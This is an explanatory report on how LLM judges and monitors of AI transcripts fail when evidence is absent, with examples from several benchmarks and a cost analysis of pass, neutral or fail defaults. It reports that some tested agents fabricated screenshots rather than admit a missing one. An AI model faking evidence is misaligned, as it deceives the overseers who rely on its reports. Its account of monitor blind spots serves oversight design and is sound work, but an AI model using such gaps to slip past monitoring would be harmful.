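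Targeted audits avoid most of the problem. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a related tool that writes scenarios for one behaviour and has the judge score that behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Petri in a similar way, with a separate seed and rubric for each kind of failure. In its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, the auditor makes a clearly harmful request, so a score of 1 means the judge observed a clear refusal. Scores of 5 to 7 mean meaningful partial assistance, so software that recorded a 5 when scoring failed would be recording that the model had partly helped.

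Even in a targeted audit, the auditor may never make the request, and then no level of the jailbreak rubric describes the transcript. A yes-or-no field for whether the auditor made the request would cover this case and provide the denominator for calculating rates.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied what happens when a judge lacks the material that an answer should be based on. In one of their examples, a user asked about the typical cost of adding a storey to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't answer from them. A judge that saw only this reply, which looked like a careful abstention, found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the abstention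 was unjustified.

Kumar and colleagues then took 49 categories of error from four datasets. Before scoring, they coded each category by where the evidence for the error lies. A grammar mistake, for example, is visible in the text itself, while a mistranslation shows only next to the original. They measured how the share of errors that the judge found changed once it received the source:

| Where the evidence lies | Mean change in the share of errors found |
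|---|---|
| Entirely in the text | −0.10 |
| Entirely outside the text | +0.21 |

Across all 49 categories, the rank correlation between the code and the change was 0.65. Kumar and colleagues call the relationship fragile. The losses occurred in translations out of English, where adding the source lowered the judge's results by 7 to 11 percentage points, perhaps because the judge then gave more weight to meaning in languages it handles less well. Without these translations, the correlation was 0.58.

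A stronger judge did not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues had three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, decide whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

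Missing evidence can make a judge too strict as well as too lenient. On news summaries, a judge without the source article flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones. A monitor that lacks evidence may therefore raise too many alarms or too few, so shifting all its scores in one direction won't correct them.

These datasets contain faulty texts rather than misconduct by agents, so the effects may differ in size when judges evaluate agents. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, testing AI agents on 114 computer tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when the judge saw only the finished files, but 33.3% when the judge could also inspect the agent's actions, logs and screenshots. The second judge was also told to give zero for fabricated evidence, which explains part of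 the gap, but detecting a fabrication often requires seeing how the agent produced the file.

Checking that a log exists is not enough either. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) used 64 artificial cases to test whether an agent's records were enough to answer questions such as who acted and under what authority. A simple rule that accepted any trace of the agent's activity as sufficient overstated what the records showed in 75% of the cases. That percentage depends on how Solozobov damaged the records, but the error is easy to make with real ones. For example, an invoice agent's log might list every payment without showing who approved it.

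Giving a judge the wrong document can do more harm than giving it none. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source that belonged to a different answer, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A visibility field should therefore name the evidence the judge saw, such as the payment log for this invoice, and not just state that a log was attached.

### Judges that refuse to read dangerous material

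Safety tests contain harmful requests, and a judge may refuse to score them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports this problem in a Portuguese benchmark with six safety items. The judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six for every tested model, regardless of the answer. The safety average was therefore based on four items, with no indication that two were missing. The provider's software returned each refusal as a normal response, so a count of technical errors would have missed it. Menezes and colleagues then found the same refusals in all eight of their earlier result files for this benchmark.

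The same two items were missing for every model, so the averages compare the models on the same four items. The new Manacá model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a competitor, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. If the missing scores could be anything from 1 to 10, the averages over all six items would lie between 6.3 and 9.3 for Manacá and between 6.8 and 9.8 for Tucano2-qwen. Filling in the midpoint of 5.5 for each missing score would give averages of 7.8 and 8.3, which look precise but don't show the refusals.

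Four items are too few to rank the models, as Menezes and colleagues acknowledge. On a separate set of 218 safety prompts, Manacá refused 97.2% and Tucano2-qwen 70.6%, which reverses the order. The larger test counts refusals, while the four-item test rates answer quality. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items next to each average, and they recommend reporting how often the judge refuses each item.

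Refusals also vary between judges. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two judges to rate the auditor's behaviour in 893 Petri transcripts. Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. The researchers averaged the two ratings, used a single rating where only one judge had answered, and dropped transcripts that neither judge had rated.

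This rule loses at most nine transcripts, but it changes which models rate the dangerous ones. If Opus 5 tends to rate one point lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, the transcripts Opus 5 declined will score half a point higher than the others for that reason alone.

Some software already distinguishes a missing judgment from a low score. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* describes a test that gives an agent 1 for a safe response to a harmful request and 0 for an unsafe one. If a content filter blocks the judge, the software marks the case inconclusive, because a 0 would record the agent as unsafe.

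### An alarm that a failed score cannot trigger

A monitoring system often raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful, and a person reads every transcript that scores at least 7 out of 10. The LLM judge fails to score 200 transcripts, and the software stores a 5 for each. If 20 of these are harmful, no threshold above 5 can catch more than 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts, even if the judge scores all the others correctly.

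Suppose the judge gives a score of 7 or higher to 72 of the 80 harmful transcripts it scores, and to 97 of the 9,720 harmless ones. An analyst who tests the judge only on scored transcripts will report that it catches 90% of the harmful ones (72/80), but the system catches only 72% of all harmful transcripts (72/100).

The company could lower the threshold to 5 or send the failures to a person separately. Suppose 78 of the scored harmful transcripts and 500 of the scored harmless ones get at least a 5:

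| Rule | Harmful transcripts caught | Transcripts to read |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 7, failures stored as 5 | 72 | 169 |
| Alarm at 5, failures stored as 5 | 98 | 778 |
| Alarm at 7, a person reads all failures | 92 | 369 |

Lowering the threshold catches six more harmful transcripts than reading the failures does, but it more than doubles the work because it also flags hundreds of harmless transcripts with real scores of 5 or 6.

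In this example, a judge failure is evidence that the transcript is harmful. The judge fails on 20% of the harmful transcripts and 1.8% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 11, so one in ten failed transcripts is harmful, compared with one in a hundred overall. Recording each failure as a 5 discards this information. If random server faults had caused the failures instead, only about 2 of the 200 failed transcripts would be harmful.

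Leaving the failures out of the average and counting them separately, as Inspect does, would reveal that 200 scores are missing. Someone would still have to decide whether a missing score should trigger an alarm.

### Pass, neutral or fail

A system that has to act on every transcript can treat absent evidence as a pass, a neutral result or a fail. If the system uses an alarm threshold, a neutral score has the same effect as either a pass or a fail, depending on the threshold. For example, a 5 counts as a pass if the alarm goes off at 7 or higher, but as a fail if it goes off at 5 or higher.

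The choice between pass and fail depends on what each error costs. Let *h* be the probability that a transcript without usable evidence is harmful, *C*_miss the cost of missing a harmful transcript and *C*_false the cost of acting against a harmless one. Passing the transcript costs *hC*_miss on average, and failing it costs (1 − *h*)*C*_false. Failing is cheaper when

$$h>\frac{C_\text{false}}{C_\text{miss}+C_\text{false}}.$$

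Suppose a missed harmful transcript costs 1,000 euros, stopping a harmless agent costs 50 euros, and having a person investigate costs 10 euros. Failing is then cheaper than passing when *h* is above 4.8%. The shares in the table are invented, and the calculation assumes that the person always finds the truth:

| Why evidence is absent | Share harmful | Cost of a pass | Cost of a fail | Cost of referral |
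|---|---|---|---|---|
| No occasion | 0.1% | 1 euro | 50 euros | 10 euros |
| Log missing | 3% | 30 euros | 48.50 euros | 10 euros |
| Judge refused | 10% | 100 euros | 45 euros | 10 euros |

Passing is the best choice when the agent had no opportunity for misconduct, and referral is best in the other two cases. A pipeline that stores all three cases as the same number can't apply different rules to them.

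*WeaveBench* requires its judge to find evidence for every requirement itself and gives no credit for a requirement the judge can't verify. Suppose a file has to meet five requirements, and the judge confirms four but can't check the fifth, which is mandatory. Counting the fifth as a pass would give the file a score of 1.0, and half credit would give 0.9. *WeaveBench* counts it as unmet, which caps the file's score at 0.40 because the requirement is mandatory, and the whole task then misses the pass mark of 0.8.

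Li and colleagues soften the rule in two ways. If a required file is missing, the judge first searches the record of the agent's actions and can give half credit if it finds evidence of the work, so this 0.5 is not a default value. If the judge itself breaks down, the software retries and then marks the case as "judging failed" instead of failing the agent.

The main objection to failing agents by default is that it penalises them for incomplete records. An agent whose log was lost fails even if it did the work. Li and colleagues describe a similar risk in their rescoring of OSWorld, another test of computer use, where the judge also failed agents by default. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the right response is to report this. The judge could give too little credit to an agent that works from screenshots if its refusal was visible only on the screen. That agent passed 77.3% of the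 tasks, and one that used only text commands passed 79.1%. Li and colleagues call these pass rates conservative lower bounds, so the 1.8-point gap doesn't establish which agent was better.

Treating missing evidence as a failure by default can also encourage agents to invent it. Li and colleagues let agents skip a screenshot they couldn't take, explain why and lose only the points for that file, yet some agents still fabricated the image. They recommend recognising honest abstention in the scoring, so that agents score higher for admitting a gap than for faking the evidence.

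The objection is much weaker if the fail is provisional. The system withholds the pass, and a person looks for the missing log before anyone holds the gap against the agent. This is manageable for 200 transcripts. If a company monitors a million a day and 2% lack evidence, people would have to check 20,000 a day, so the company may have to investigate only those with the most at stake and a random sample of the rest.

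But if no record of the payments exists, a person can't recover one, so the invoice agent's transcript should stay "undetermined" and be counted separately from passes and fails. The company should also start recording payments.
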